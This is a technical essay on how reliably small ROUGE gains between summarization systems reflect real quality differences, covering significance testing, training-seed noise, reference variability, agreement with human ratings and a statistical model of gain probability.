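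The 50 sets of articles in DUC 2004 can be too few to separate the top systems. Among older systems, DPP scored highest on Graham's preferred ROUGE variant, ahead of ICSISumm and RegSum. But no system significantly beat any of these three in paired t-tests, so DPP's lead over the other two could easily be chance.

Researchers often skip significance testing. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed the 2017 papers at the ACL conference and in the journal TACL and found that a large portion either did not test for significance or used an unsuitable test. Oh (2026), in *Position*, cites a 2024 finding that most benchmarks still omit statistical significance. Skipping the test does little harm for a half-point gain on CNN/DailyMail, where the result is almost certain in advance, but it is more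 serious for a test set of 50 or 100 documents.

Dror and colleagues also point out that most significance tests assume independent observations, while language datasets often contain related texts. For instance, several articles in a test set may report the same event. The effective number of articles is then smaller than the actual number, so the p-value is too low.

### Training noise

All of these tests compare one trained copy of each system. Retraining a system with a different random seed, the number that controls random choices such as the order of the training examples, produces a slightly different model and score. Adding more test articles does not remove this variation.

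Hagmann and colleagues trained BART on CNN/DailyMail with 18 seeds and found a standard deviation below 0.2 points for each ROUGE variant. Noise of 0.2 matters when the gain is only 0.5, although they call it negligible. If each of two systems has a training noise of 0.2 and researchers train each of them *r* times, training noise contributes a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/*r*) to the difference between their averages. With one run each, that is 0.28. Adding the sampling error of 0.093 brings the combined standard error to 0.30, so a half-point gap is only 1.7 standard errors, compared with 5.4 from sampling error alone, and is no longer significant. With five runs each, the gap is about 3 standard errors.

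Training noise matters only when the claim is about the method. For someone who wants to use a particular released model, a significance test over articles is enough, because they will be using that exact copy.

Seed effects can be much larger than they were for BART. The same study analyzed R3F, a way of training BART that penalizes it for changing its output in response to small random disturbances to its input. Seeds accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in R3F's ROUGE-1 scores, but that is a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, twice the typical reported gain. The percentage is small because the total variance includes the large differences between individual articles, which average out over a test set, while the effect of a seed does not. The estimate is rough because it rests on five seeds and pools settings that worked well with settings that worked badly.

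The noise also varies by task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), language models trained with five seeds had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.5 points on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, and 4.3 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BART's figure is therefore a poor guide to other models and datasets.

### Reporting the best of several runs

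Training noise becomes more misleading when researchers run a system several times and publish only the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best run will on average exceed the system's true mean by the following amounts:

| Runs | Lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
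| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 |

A new system that is exactly as good as the old one will appear about 0.3 points better if its developers compare the best of ten runs with a single run of the baseline. The best run may keep most of this lead on new articles, so a significance test over articles will not expose the problem. The lead comes from the extra runs, and the baseline could have gained as much from ten runs of its own.

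The R3F paper reports 44.38 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, the maximum over ten seeds, against 44.16 for BART. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.2, picking the best of ten could by itself add 0.31, which is more than the reported gain of 0.22. The baseline score also matches the one in the original BART paper, so it was probably copied from there.

Selection does not seem to explain the whole gap. When Hagmann and colleagues retrained both systems, the best R3F model scored 44.72 and the best BART model 44.15, a larger gap than the published one. Choosing from 30 R3F models and 18 BART models gave R3F only a slight advantage. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001) but small, with an effect size of about 0.1 standard deviations.

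The result reversed when they averaged over all the R3F settings listed in the original paper. R3F fell to 41.06, three points below BART. Most of the loss came from one setting, the strength of the penalty. The average is a harsh standard, because a sensible user would try several strengths on development data and discard the bad ones. But the original paper presented R3F as a way to make training less sensitive to such settings, and the experiment counts against that claim. A fair report would give the average over seeds for the chosen setting, the number of settings tried, and both figures for the baseline.

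Repeated training takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate the noise from a single run. They trained ten language models of a billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks on which these models' scores varied more also tended to be those on which scores varied more between the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A researcher who can train only once can therefore score the last few checkpoints of that run. If those scores differ by half a point, a half-point gain over another system is weak evidence of a real improvement.

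Heineman and colleagues then divided a benchmark's signal, the gap between the best and worst models relative to the average score, by this noise. The ratio predicted how often small models would rank training datasets in the same order as larger models did (a correlation of 0.79), but signal or noise alone did not. Their 30 benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so the correlation may differ for ROUGE. Still, the reasoning applies to any benchmark on which the leading systems are half a point apart, because it can rank them reliably only if its noise is very low.

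### Other references

A ranking can also change because different people wrote the reference summaries. On the *SummEval* articles, drawing a new set of references reversed the order of about one pair of systems in four. *References Matter* repeated the experiment with only four language models on three datasets. The average tau between ROUGE-1 rankings from two draws of references was about 0.6 on the 100 *SummEval* articles, 0.5 on 48 documents from twelve genres, and 0.99 on 489 news articles from DUC 2004.

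The researchers suspect that DUC 2004 is so stable because its summaries are limited to 75 characters. A simpler explanation is that the models' ROUGE-1 scores are further apart there, spanning 10.3 points with at least about 2 points between any two models. On the *SummEval* articles, all four models score within 1.7 points of each other. New references can easily reverse a gap of half a point but will seldom reverse one of several points.

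A full test set would remove some of this instability, but the scores would still depend on the style of the references. A system that has learned to write like the CNN/DailyMail highlights may lose its lead when it is scored against ordinary summaries, and a significance test on the original references can't detect this.

Using more references per article makes rankings more stable. On *SummEval*, ROUGE needed five to ten references to match the stability of BERTScore with one. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings. But stability is not enough reason to choose a metric, since ranking systems by summary length would also give the same result whoever wrote the references.

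### Other datasets

A significant gain on one dataset may not extend to another. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this with parsers, programs that analyze the grammar of sentences. When they drew test sets from one large collection, the winner of a comparison with a p-value near 0.05 was also better on the whole collection 92% of the time. They then took comparisons with similar p-values on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus. The winner also won on two other sections 83% and 71% of the time, but on the Brown corpus, which covers a wider range of writing, it won only 48% of the time, no better than chance.

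R3F's developers reported a gain of 6.1 ROUGE-1 points over BART on a dataset of Reddit posts. They did not say how they divided the posts into training and test sets, so Hagmann and colleagues tested the gain using another group's division. They found only one significant improvement, a small one in ROUGE-2.

Papers often deal with this by averaging over several datasets, but one unusual dataset can dominate the average. Oh proposes three checks for such a lead:

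- **Effect size:** the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across datasets should exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate:** the leading system should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- **Breakdown point:** it should take the removal of more than 20% of the datasets to erase the lead.

Suppose a new summarizer gains 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 ROUGE points on three datasets and loses 0.3 and 0.5 on two others, for an average gain of 0.5. Its effect size of 0.35 passes, but its win rate of exactly 60% fails. Removing the first of the five datasets turns the average gain into a loss of about 0.1, so the breakdown point is 20%, which also fails.

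Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, none of them for summarization, and compared up to 20 leading models on each. The share of model pairs that failed at least one check, which Oh calls the fragility rate, ranged from 39% on a test of general knowledge to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. It was above half on six of the ten leaderboards. On the general-knowledge test, the rate was about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57.

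These rates do not mean that half of the leaders lead by chance. A pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of the three checks, and the breakdown point removes the datasets most favorable to the leader, which is a severe test when two models are close. A system may also be reliably better on long documents and reliably worse on short ones. Its average lead would then be fragile in Oh's sense even though every individual difference was significant. Someone choosing a summarizer for long documents would learn more from the separate results than from the average.

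## How often people agree with a gap of a given size

A gain can pass all of these checks and still come from a bias in ROUGE. Several studies have therefore taken systems that people had already rated and measured how often ROUGE ranks two of them in the same order as people did. Some of these studies measured this separately for small and large gaps.

For news summarizers, human judgments match the ROUGE ranking in anywhere from about half of system pairs, which is no better than guessing, to 89%. Most of this variation comes from which pairs are compared. ROUGE quite reliably separates good systems from terrible ones, but a typical paper compares two good systems.

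### Contest systems of every quality

The 89% comes from *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues, 2012), which used data from the NIST contests of 2008 to 2011. Each year, 43 to 58 systems wrote 100-word summaries of 44 to 48 sets of news articles, and people wrote four reference summaries for each set. NIST's assessors gave the summaries pyramid scores and responsiveness grades. The four years contain about 5,300 pairs of systems.

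The researchers tried three ROUGE variants, each with and without stopwords. ROUGE-2 with stopwords agreed best with the assessors, matching their choice of system in 89% of pairs by pyramid score and 83% by responsiveness. The figures for ROUGE-1 were 87% and 82%. Agreement with the pyramid scores was probably higher because they, like ROUGE, depend on references, while responsiveness grades do not. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, the ROUGE-2 scores and the assessors' scores both showed a significant difference but in opposite directions.

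When the ROUGE-2 gap between a pair of systems was below 1.3 points (0.013 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale), the system with the higher score was the wrong choice about half of the time. Errors fell sharply as the gap grew, and there were none above 4 points.

"About half" is a rough reading of a bar chart. ROUGE-2 disagreed with the pyramid scores on 11% of all pairs, so if it was wrong on half of the pairs with gaps below 1.3 points, those pairs made up at most 22% of the total. Elsewhere in the paper, Owczarzak and colleagues write more cautiously that "a large fraction" of conclusions from such gaps would contradict the human evaluation.

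The two thresholds also do not apply to CNN/DailyMail. With fewer than 50 sets of articles, chance can easily produce a one-point gap, as Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found on the 2008 data. Some of the disagreement below 1.3 points is therefore sampling noise, which would be far smaller on CNN/DailyMail. The rest is metric bias, and the study does not measure the two separately.

### The better half of the contest

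Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, went back to the same four contests but kept only the top 30 systems for each task, roughly those at or above the median in the human ratings. They also included a second task from each year, in which systems summarized new articles for someone who had already read the earlier ones. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, so the eight tasks give 3,480. The table shows how often each ROUGE variant and the assessors preferred the same system, whether or not the difference was significant:

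| Variant | Agreement with responsiveness | Agreement with pyramid scores |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 61% | 66% |
| ROUGE-2 | 63% | 69% |
| ROUGE-3 | 63% | 68% |
| ROUGE-4 | 64% | 65% |
| ROUGE-L | 59% | 63% |

In the earlier study, ROUGE-2 had agreed with the assessors on 83% and 89% of pairs. The added task may explain a little of the drop, but Rankel and colleagues attribute it to leaving out the weaker systems, which removed the easy pairs. The lower figures are the relevant ones when reading a paper about a competitive new system.

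Rankel and colleagues also asked whether differences that are significant in ROUGE are also significant in human ratings. They ran two Wilcoxon tests on each pair, one on the ROUGE scores and one on the ratings. Of the differences that were significant by ROUGE-1, only 24% were also significant by responsiveness and 37% by pyramid score.

These percentages are only slightly higher than the rates among all 3,480 pairs, where the responsiveness grades differed significantly in 19% of pairs and the pyramid scores in 27%. Among these systems, a significant ROUGE-1 difference therefore barely raised the chance that the assessors' ratings would also differ significantly.

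The other 76% or 63% of ROUGE-1's significant differences may still be real, because a non-significant result in the human ratings means only that the assessors' data could not establish a difference. Suppose ROUGE-1 finds 100 significant differences, and in all 100 cases people would prefer the higher-scoring system if enough of them read enough summaries. If the human evaluation is small and has only a 30% chance of detecting each difference, it will confirm about 30 of them, and ROUGE-1 will seem to be wrong about 70% of the time even though it was right in every case.

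The contest data suggest this concern is serious. On the main task, the responsiveness grades showed significant differences in 150 of the 435 pairs of systems in 2010 but only 5 in 2011. So in 2011 the grades would have failed to confirm most of the significant differences found by even an excellent metric. Rankel and colleagues were surprised by how few differences the assessors' ratings showed, and suggest that 100-word summaries may be too short to reveal differences between systems.

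### Requiring several variants to agree

A stricter rule worked better. Rankel and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if several ROUGE variants all found it significant. Besides ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, they used ROUGE-4, which counts sequences of four words, and ROUGE-BE, which counts pairs of grammatically related words. These are some of their results for the pyramid scores of 2008 to 2010:

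| Variants that must agree | Differences that pyramid scores confirmed | Pyramid differences found |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 43% | 69% |
| ROUGE-1 and 2 | 57% | 62% |
| ROUGE-1, 2 and 4 | 71% | 40% |
| ROUGE-1, 2, 4 and BE | 77% | 36% |

In those three years, the pyramid scores showed 831 significant differences among 2,610 pairs. The percentages imply that ROUGE-1 alone flagged about 1,330 pairs, of which about 570 were correct, while the four variants together flagged about 390, of which about 300 were correct. Requiring all four to agree removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses nearly two-thirds of the differences that the assessors' ratings established. A gain that passes this stricter test is therefore much more credible, though it may still be real if it fails.

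The 77% is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the four variants partly for their performance on the same contests. On the 2011 data, the pyramid scores confirmed only 40% of the flagged differences on one task and 27% on the other. For responsiveness on the main task, the rule found none of the five significant differences. Its overall accuracy on the main pyramid task was 89%, but declaring every pair equal would have scored 91%.

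### Half a point on CNN/DailyMail

The contest systems are very old, and none of these results isolates gaps as small as the half point that papers on CNN/DailyMail typically report. Deutsch and colleagues measured agreement at that size directly, using the relevance ratings in *SummEval* for 16 systems and REALSumm, the set of fact counts by Bhandari's group, for 25. All of these systems date from before 2021.

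Their method is to compute Kendall's tau only on pairs whose metric scores lie within a chosen distance of each other. Let *x* be a system's average metric score on the full test set. For a lower limit *ℓ* and an upper limit *u*, keep the pairs of systems *i* and *j* for which

*ℓ* ≤ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ *u*.

The restricted correlation is the tau between *x* and the average human rating over only these pairs. Setting *ℓ* to 0 and *u* to 0.5 ROUGE-1 points keeps only close pairs, such as NEUSUM and RNES from the *SummEval* table at the start. NEUSUM leads by 0.42 ROUGE-1 points, but the experts rated RNES higher, so the pair counts as a disagreement.

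| Ratings | Metric | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* | ROUGE-1 | 0.45 | 0.08 (gap up to 0.5) |
| REALSumm | ROUGE-1 | 0.73 | 0.0 (gap up to 0.5) |
| *SummEval* | BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest fifth of pairs) |

Taken at face value, the ROUGE-1 results mean that a typical reported gain is almost useless for predicting which system people would prefer. The respectable correlations over all pairs come from pairs with large gaps. In REALSumm, for example, the systems fall into groups of low, medium and high quality about 5 ROUGE points apart, and any two systems from different groups are easy to rank.

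The tau of 0.08 rests on very little data, though. Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, and in a fifth of those, or 24, the two systems score within half a point of each other. A tau of 0.08 over 24 pairs means that ROUGE-1 ranked 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly, which is 54% correct. One more correct pair would have doubled tau to 0.17. A tau of 0.45 over all 120 pairs implies about 87 correct, so ROUGE-1 ranked about 74 of the other 96 correctly, or 77%.

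If the 24 pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would run from roughly 35% to 72%. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs share systems. If the experts rated one system too generously on these 100 articles, the error would affect several pairs at once. The upper end is about the accuracy ROUGE-1 achieved over all pairs, so the *SummEval* result alone doesn't rule out that ROUGE-1 is as accurate on close pairs as on the rest. That would be surprising, though, because small gaps are harder for any imperfect metric.

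REALSumm agrees with *SummEval*, but the two are not fully independent because both use CNN/DailyMail articles and include some of the same systems, such as T5 and BART.

Errors in the human ratings lower the measured agreement further. When Deutsch and colleagues redrew the 100 articles at random, the tau between two human rankings of the same systems reached only 0.80 to 0.85. The human order of roughly 8 to 10% of all pairs thus depended on which articles the raters saw, and the share must be higher for systems of similar quality. If a metric picks the truly better system with probability *a*, the human averages do so with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, then

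observed agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

With *a* = 0.75 and *h* = 0.70, the two agree on only 60% of pairs. Noisy ratings move agreement toward 50% even when the metric is fairly good.

Deutsch and colleagues warn that there are few close pairs and perhaps too few human judgments to tell similar systems apart. Definitive conclusions may therefore not be possible, and they offer the correlations as their best estimates. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) repeats the near-zero figure and recommends that researchers keep collecting human judgments on the latest systems, which are likely to be close in quality.

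BERTScore did better on the 24 pairs with the closest BERTScores. Its tau of 0.42 corresponds to 17 correct, or 71%, almost the same as ROUGE-1's accuracy over all pairs. But these are different from the 24 pairs used for ROUGE-1, and the interval of about 51% to 85% overlaps heavily with ROUGE-1's.

### Newer systems and different questions

Liu and colleagues collected a larger set of ratings that allows a similar test, covering twelve systems, mostly from 2020 to 2022, on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. They divided the 66 pairs of systems into six groups of eleven by the size of the gap in the share of reference facts their summaries contained. In the group with the smallest gaps, ROUGE-1 ranked six pairs correctly and five incorrectly, a tau of 0.09. It ranked nine of eleven correctly in the next group and made no mistakes in the other four. BERTScore did no better in the group with the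 smallest gaps, with five right and six wrong, so its advantage in *SummEval* may not be general.

But these groups are based on the gap in human scores, while a reader of a paper knows only the gap in ROUGE. The grouping also makes a poor result almost inevitable when two systems have nearly equal human scores, because their order is largely chance and even a perfect metric would often disagree with it.

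The published averages allow a calculation closer to the one by Deutsch and colleagues. Fifteen of the 66 pairs of systems are within half a point of each other in ROUGE-1 F1. In only 8 of those 15 did the summaries from the system with the higher ROUGE score contain more of the reference facts. On the version of the fact score that penalizes length, that system scored higher in 12 of the 15.

GLOBAL and FROST show the difference. GLOBAL leads by 0.27 ROUGE-1 points. Its summaries contain fewer of the reference facts (36.4% against 38.4%), but they are also shorter (56 words against 63), and after the length penalty GLOBAL leads by 34.1 to 33.7. ROUGE F1 also penalizes unneeded words, so it ranks the two systems in the same order as the length-penalized score.

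Fifteen pairs are too few to establish an accuracy of 80%; the interval runs from about 55% to 93%. Still, the calculation raises a doubt about the zero correlation in REALSumm. Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE F1 with fact counts that don't penalize length, so some of the disagreement they found may have been due to length rather than content. This would not explain the *SummEval* result, because the experts there marked down redundancy and excess detail.

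Changing what raters see has an even larger effect. Over all twelve systems, ROUGE-1 F1 had a tau of 0.64 with the length-adjusted fact scores on CNN/DailyMail, which means they agreed on 82% of pairs. With ratings from people who saw the article but no reference, tau was −0.21, or agreement on 39% of pairs. These raters tended to favor longer summaries, which may explain part of the reversal.

Making a large language model's summary more like the reference may not improve it if people already prefer the model's version. For *References Matter*, three master's students rated human summaries of 48 documents from twelve genres alongside summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They often rated the models' summaries above the human references. The metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings. But this too was a comparison of similar systems, since the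 models' average relevance ratings all lay between 4.07 and 4.26 on the five-point scale, and four systems form only six pairs.

### High scores or narrow ranges

Agreement was low among the best contest systems, and *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) presents evidence that automatic metrics fail on good summaries in particular. The contest ratings included few summaries as good as those of later systems, so Peyrard compared metrics with each other instead of with people. A search algorithm generated about 160,000 summaries of the articles from the 2008 and 2009 contests, each time trying to maximize one of five metrics. The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the original contest summaries, but −0.19 on the generated summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. When two metrics rank a pair of summaries differently,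 at least one must be wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, objected that Peyrard had compared a wide range of scores with a narrow one. They generated about 420 summaries for each CNN/DailyMail test article and split them into thirds by average score. This is how well ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 agreed:

| Summaries | Tau between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 |
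|---|---|
| All | 0.75 |
| Lowest third | 0.38 |
| Middle third | 0.47 |
| Top third | 0.53 |

For these two metrics, agreement is highest in the top third, where it should be lowest if high quality were the problem. Other pairs of metrics show no clear trend. Bhandari and colleagues also repeated another of Peyrard's experiments, which had found that as summaries improve, a gain on one metric becomes less likely to be a gain on all of them. The same decline appeared when they replaced the metric scores with random numbers, so it is not evidence about the metrics.

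The objection is convincing, so a half-point gap between two mediocre systems deserves as much suspicion as one between two excellent systems. But both studies rank individual summaries of the same article, and neither uses human ratings, so they cannot show how accurate ROUGE is for whole systems.

In REALSumm, Bhandari and colleagues measured how well metrics correlate with human fact counts as they narrowed the group to the systems with the highest counts. When the group mixed systems that copy sentences with systems that write their own, every metric lost its correlation as the group shrank. Among the 14 systems that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2 remained highly correlated with the fact counts however few systems were left. There were too few systems for significance tests, so this is only a hint that ROUGE works better when the competing systems are of the same kind.

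### The same question in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have far more human ratings and have found a similar pattern. Their traditional metric is BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts word sequences shared with a human reference. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined 1,362 pairs of systems from a 2019 contest in which each system typically received 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings. Papers mostly reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, and gaps of that size matched an improvement in the human ratings only about half the time. Even among pairs with a gap of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter did not differ significantly in the ratings.

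Mathur and colleagues required a significant human preference for the higher-scoring system, so many of the failures are pairs for which the ratings showed no clear difference. "Half of the time" therefore does not mean that people preferred the lower-scoring system in the other half of cases, as it would in a coin toss.

They also showed that a few bad systems can make a metric look better than it is. Across 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without the two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing two of the eleven systems lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Rankel and colleagues had seen a similar drop in summarization when they left out the lowest-ranked systems.

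Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, built the kind of table that a reader of summarization papers would want. They had human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems, almost none of them based on large language models. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs nearest to it and counted how often the metric and the raters preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve,

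accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*bx*)),

where *x* is the gap, *a* is the highest accuracy the metric can reach, and *b* controls how quickly it gets there. For BLEU, the curve gives these values:

| BLEU gap | Estimated agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 55% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 1.79 | 75% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

BLEU never reaches 90% agreement with people. CometKiwi, one of the best newer metrics, reaches it at a gap of 0.85 on its own scale. It is a trained model that compares a translation directly with the source text, without a reference.

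The first row is similar to the 54% that Deutsch and colleagues found for half a point of ROUGE-1, but only because the scales happen to line up, so neither number is evidence for the other. The curve is also least reliable at the low end. At a gap of zero, the formula gives *a*/2, which is about 45% for BLEU, although people should split evenly between two systems with equal scores.

The averages in the table combine two kinds of comparison that gave very different results. When a research group compared a system with its own improved version, a gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human ratings about 90% of the time. When the two systems came from different teams, the same gain agreed only about 55% of the time. Two versions of one system tend to make similar word choices, so any bias BLEU has toward their style mostly cancels out. Unrelated systems differ in style as well as quality,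 and both affect the BLEU gap between them.

Something similar probably holds for ROUGE, given the hint in REALSumm that it works better among systems of the same kind. If so, a half-point gain over the same model without the new component is better evidence than a half-point lead over another group's system. The summarization studies above did not separate these two cases, so the size of the difference is not yet known.

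Kocmi and colleagues also found that, over all their pairs, BLEU agreed with people 74% of the time in evaluations from 2019 to 2021 but 61% of the time in those from 2022 and 2023. CometKiwi's agreement fell from 84% to 75%. They suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality, and that changes in the test sets and rating procedure may also have contributed. A table for ROUGE based on systems from 2020 would likely overstate how often people agree with a gap of a given size between newer systems.

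Such a table would also need many more systems than any of the studies above rated on CNN/DailyMail. With 300 independent pairs at a given gap, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for the 24 close pairs in *SummEval*. If a fifth of all pairs were again within half a point, getting 300 close pairs would take about 1,500 pairs in total, or about 55 systems. Each system would need enough ratings to distinguish it from close competitors.

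## Estimating the probability that one gain is real

The 24 close pairs in *SummEval* are too few to show how often people agree with a half-point gain in ROUGE-1. A statistical model can use all the pairs if agreement rises regularly with the gap in ROUGE-1. With the *SummEval* figures, such a model gives a probability of about 59% that a half-point gain is real.

### From a correlation to a probability

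For any two systems, the metric gap is the difference between their system scores, and the human gap is the difference between their average human ratings, taken in the same order. Suppose that across pairs of systems these gaps are jointly normal. Then each gap follows a bell curve, the average human gap rises in a straight line with the metric gap, and the scatter around that line is the same everywhere. Both gaps average zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary.

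The formula needs five symbols:

- *d* is the metric gap in question, in ROUGE-1 points.
- *s* is the standard deviation of metric gaps across all pairs.
- *q* is the standard deviation of human gaps across all pairs.
- *r* is the correlation between metric gaps and human gaps.
- Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Among pairs with a metric gap of *d*, the human gaps average *r*(*q*/*s*)*d*, with a standard deviation of *q*√(1 − *r*²). The gain is real if the human gap is above zero. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives its distance from zero in standard deviations, and *q* cancels:

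P(real gain | metric gap *d*) = Φ( *r* *d* / (*s*√(1 − *r*²)) ).

A shorter form is Φ(*d*/*b*), where *b* = *s*√(1 − *r*²)/*r*. The quantity *b* is the gap at which people agree with the metric 84% of the time, so a better metric has a smaller *b*.

Deutsch and colleagues published the two numbers needed for this calculation, though they did not make it themselves. The tau between ROUGE-1 and the relevance ratings is 0.45. For jointly normal data, tau converts to a correlation through Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as tau = (2/π) arcsin(*r*). So *r* = sin(π × 0.45/2), or about 0.65. A fifth of the pairs are within 0.5 points of each other. The middle fifth of a normal distribution lies within 0.253 standard deviations of its center, so *s* = 0.5/0.253, or about 2.0. With these values, *b* is about 2.3 points.

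| ROUGE-1 gap | Probability that the gain is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 98% |

### Why close pairs look like coin tosses

For all pairs with gaps between 0 and 0.5 points, the model predicts an average agreement of 54%, or a tau of 0.09. Deutsch and colleagues observed 0.08. With so few pairs, the close match is partly luck. But it shows that even a moderately good metric will have a tau near zero when the gaps are this small, so there is no need to suppose that ROUGE has a separate defect that appears only when systems are similar.

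Systems with similar ROUGE scores can still differ in quality. Under the model, the gap in human ratings between two systems that tie on ROUGE varies about three-quarters as much as the gap between two systems chosen at random. RNES and Bottom-Up, for instance, are 0.36 ROUGE-1 points apart, but the experts in *SummEval* rated their relevance 4.06 and 3.38. A small ROUGE gap is weak evidence of which system is better.

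Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If a group of systems varies only *u* times as much in its metric scores as the full set, the correlation within the group should fall to

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.65, the expected correlation falls to 0.39 in a group that varies half as much (*u* = 0.5), although the metric is no less accurate for any particular gap.

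The same happens in other fields. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided speech recordings into two or four bands by listener rating and compared the ratings with two automatic measures of audio quality. The correlations within a band differed substantially from those across all recordings. In summarization, Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics lost their correlation with human judgments among the best systems, both on the 2008 contest data and in REALSumm. But restriction of range can't explain why ROUGE agreed better with human judgments as they narrowed the group of CNN/DailyMail systems that copy whole sentences. Those groups were small, so this may be chance.

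The wide range of systems in REALSumm may likewise explain its higher tau of 0.73, which implies a correlation of 0.91. Deutsch and colleagues don't give the spread of the gaps, but the systems form groups about 5 ROUGE points apart. If *s* is 5, a half-point gain in ROUGE-1 would have a 59% probability of being real, the same as in *SummEval*, despite the much higher correlation in REALSumm.

### Testing the assumptions

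The normality assumption fails for the data used above. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) tested whether system scores follow a normal distribution. In *SummEval*, the relevance ratings were consistent with a normal distribution (p = 0.52), but the ROUGE-1 scores were not (p < 0.01). In REALSumm, both the ROUGE-1 scores and the fact counts were consistent with one. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) also found skewed scores for many metrics on *SummEval*, but skew in the scores of single summaries matters little here because the model uses averages over many articles.

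The reason for the failure is easy to see in the scores that Fabbri and colleagues published. Fifteen systems have both a ROUGE-1 score and a relevance rating. Three of them, the pretrained models T5, BART and Pegasus, score above 44, while the other twelve lie between 39.2 and 41.4. Here is how often ROUGE-1 and the experts agreed on the 105 pairs, beside the model's prediction for the same gaps:

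| ROUGE-1 gap | Pairs | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 23 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 21 | 63% | 52% |
| 1.0 to 2.2 | 25 | 74% | 56% |
| 2.7 or more | 36 | 95% | 100% |

The observed figures barely rise until the gap passes two points, and then jump to 100%. All 36 pairs in the last row compare a pretrained model with an older system, so they are effectively a single finding that pretrained models were better. In the third row, seven of the eleven disagreements involve LEAD-3, which ranked higher with people than on ROUGE, or Bottom-Up, which ranked lower. Leaving these two out would make ROUGE look more reliable than it is. Mathur and colleagues warn against removing systems on which the metric and raters disagree, because they are evidence of the metric's errors.

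Among the twelve older systems, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance is 0.18, compared with 0.68 for all fifteen. The range formula predicts a fall to 0.35. According to the standard-error formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), a correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.26 with twelve systems, so the further drop to 0.18 could be chance. If the true correlation is 0.18, the probability that a gain is real is 54% for half a point and 64% for two points. The estimate for half a point is not very sensitive to the choice of systems, but the 81% estimate for two points may be much too high.

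Translation data test the shape of the curve better, because Kocmi and colleagues had 6,530 pairs of systems. With *b* set to 2.7 BLEU points, the model matches the middle of their fitted curve, from 65% to 80% agreement, to within about one percentage point. But it overestimates agreement for large gaps. At 6 points it predicts 99%, while BLEU's measured agreement never reached 90%. Evidently, large errors in BLEU's comparisons of systems are more common than a bell curve allows.

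A single value of *b* also doesn't account for the kind of comparison. For a difference of two BLEU points, the 90% agreement for versions of one system corresponds to a *b* of 1.6 points, and the 55% agreement for unrelated systems corresponds to a *b* of 16. If ROUGE behaves similarly, 59% is too low for many comparisons with a system's own baseline and too high for comparisons with another team's system.

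Errors in the human ratings make the metric look worse than it is, but the effect here is small. Human rankings from different samples of articles have a Kendall's tau of 0.80 to 0.85, which implies a correlation of about 0.96 by Greiner's relation. Dividing *r* by the square root of 0.96 to correct for these errors raises it from 0.65 to 0.66, which raises the probability that a half-point gain is real by less than half a percentage point.

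This correction accounts only for the choice of articles. The same three experts rated every summary, so any preferences they shared still affect the result. Fabbri and colleagues also had crowd workers rate the same summaries, and the crowd's scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The researchers attribute this to the crowd workers, who tended to give a summary similar scores on all four qualities and missed factual errors that the experts caught. Still, 59% is the probability that experts of this kind would find the summaries more relevant, and it may not hold for other readers.

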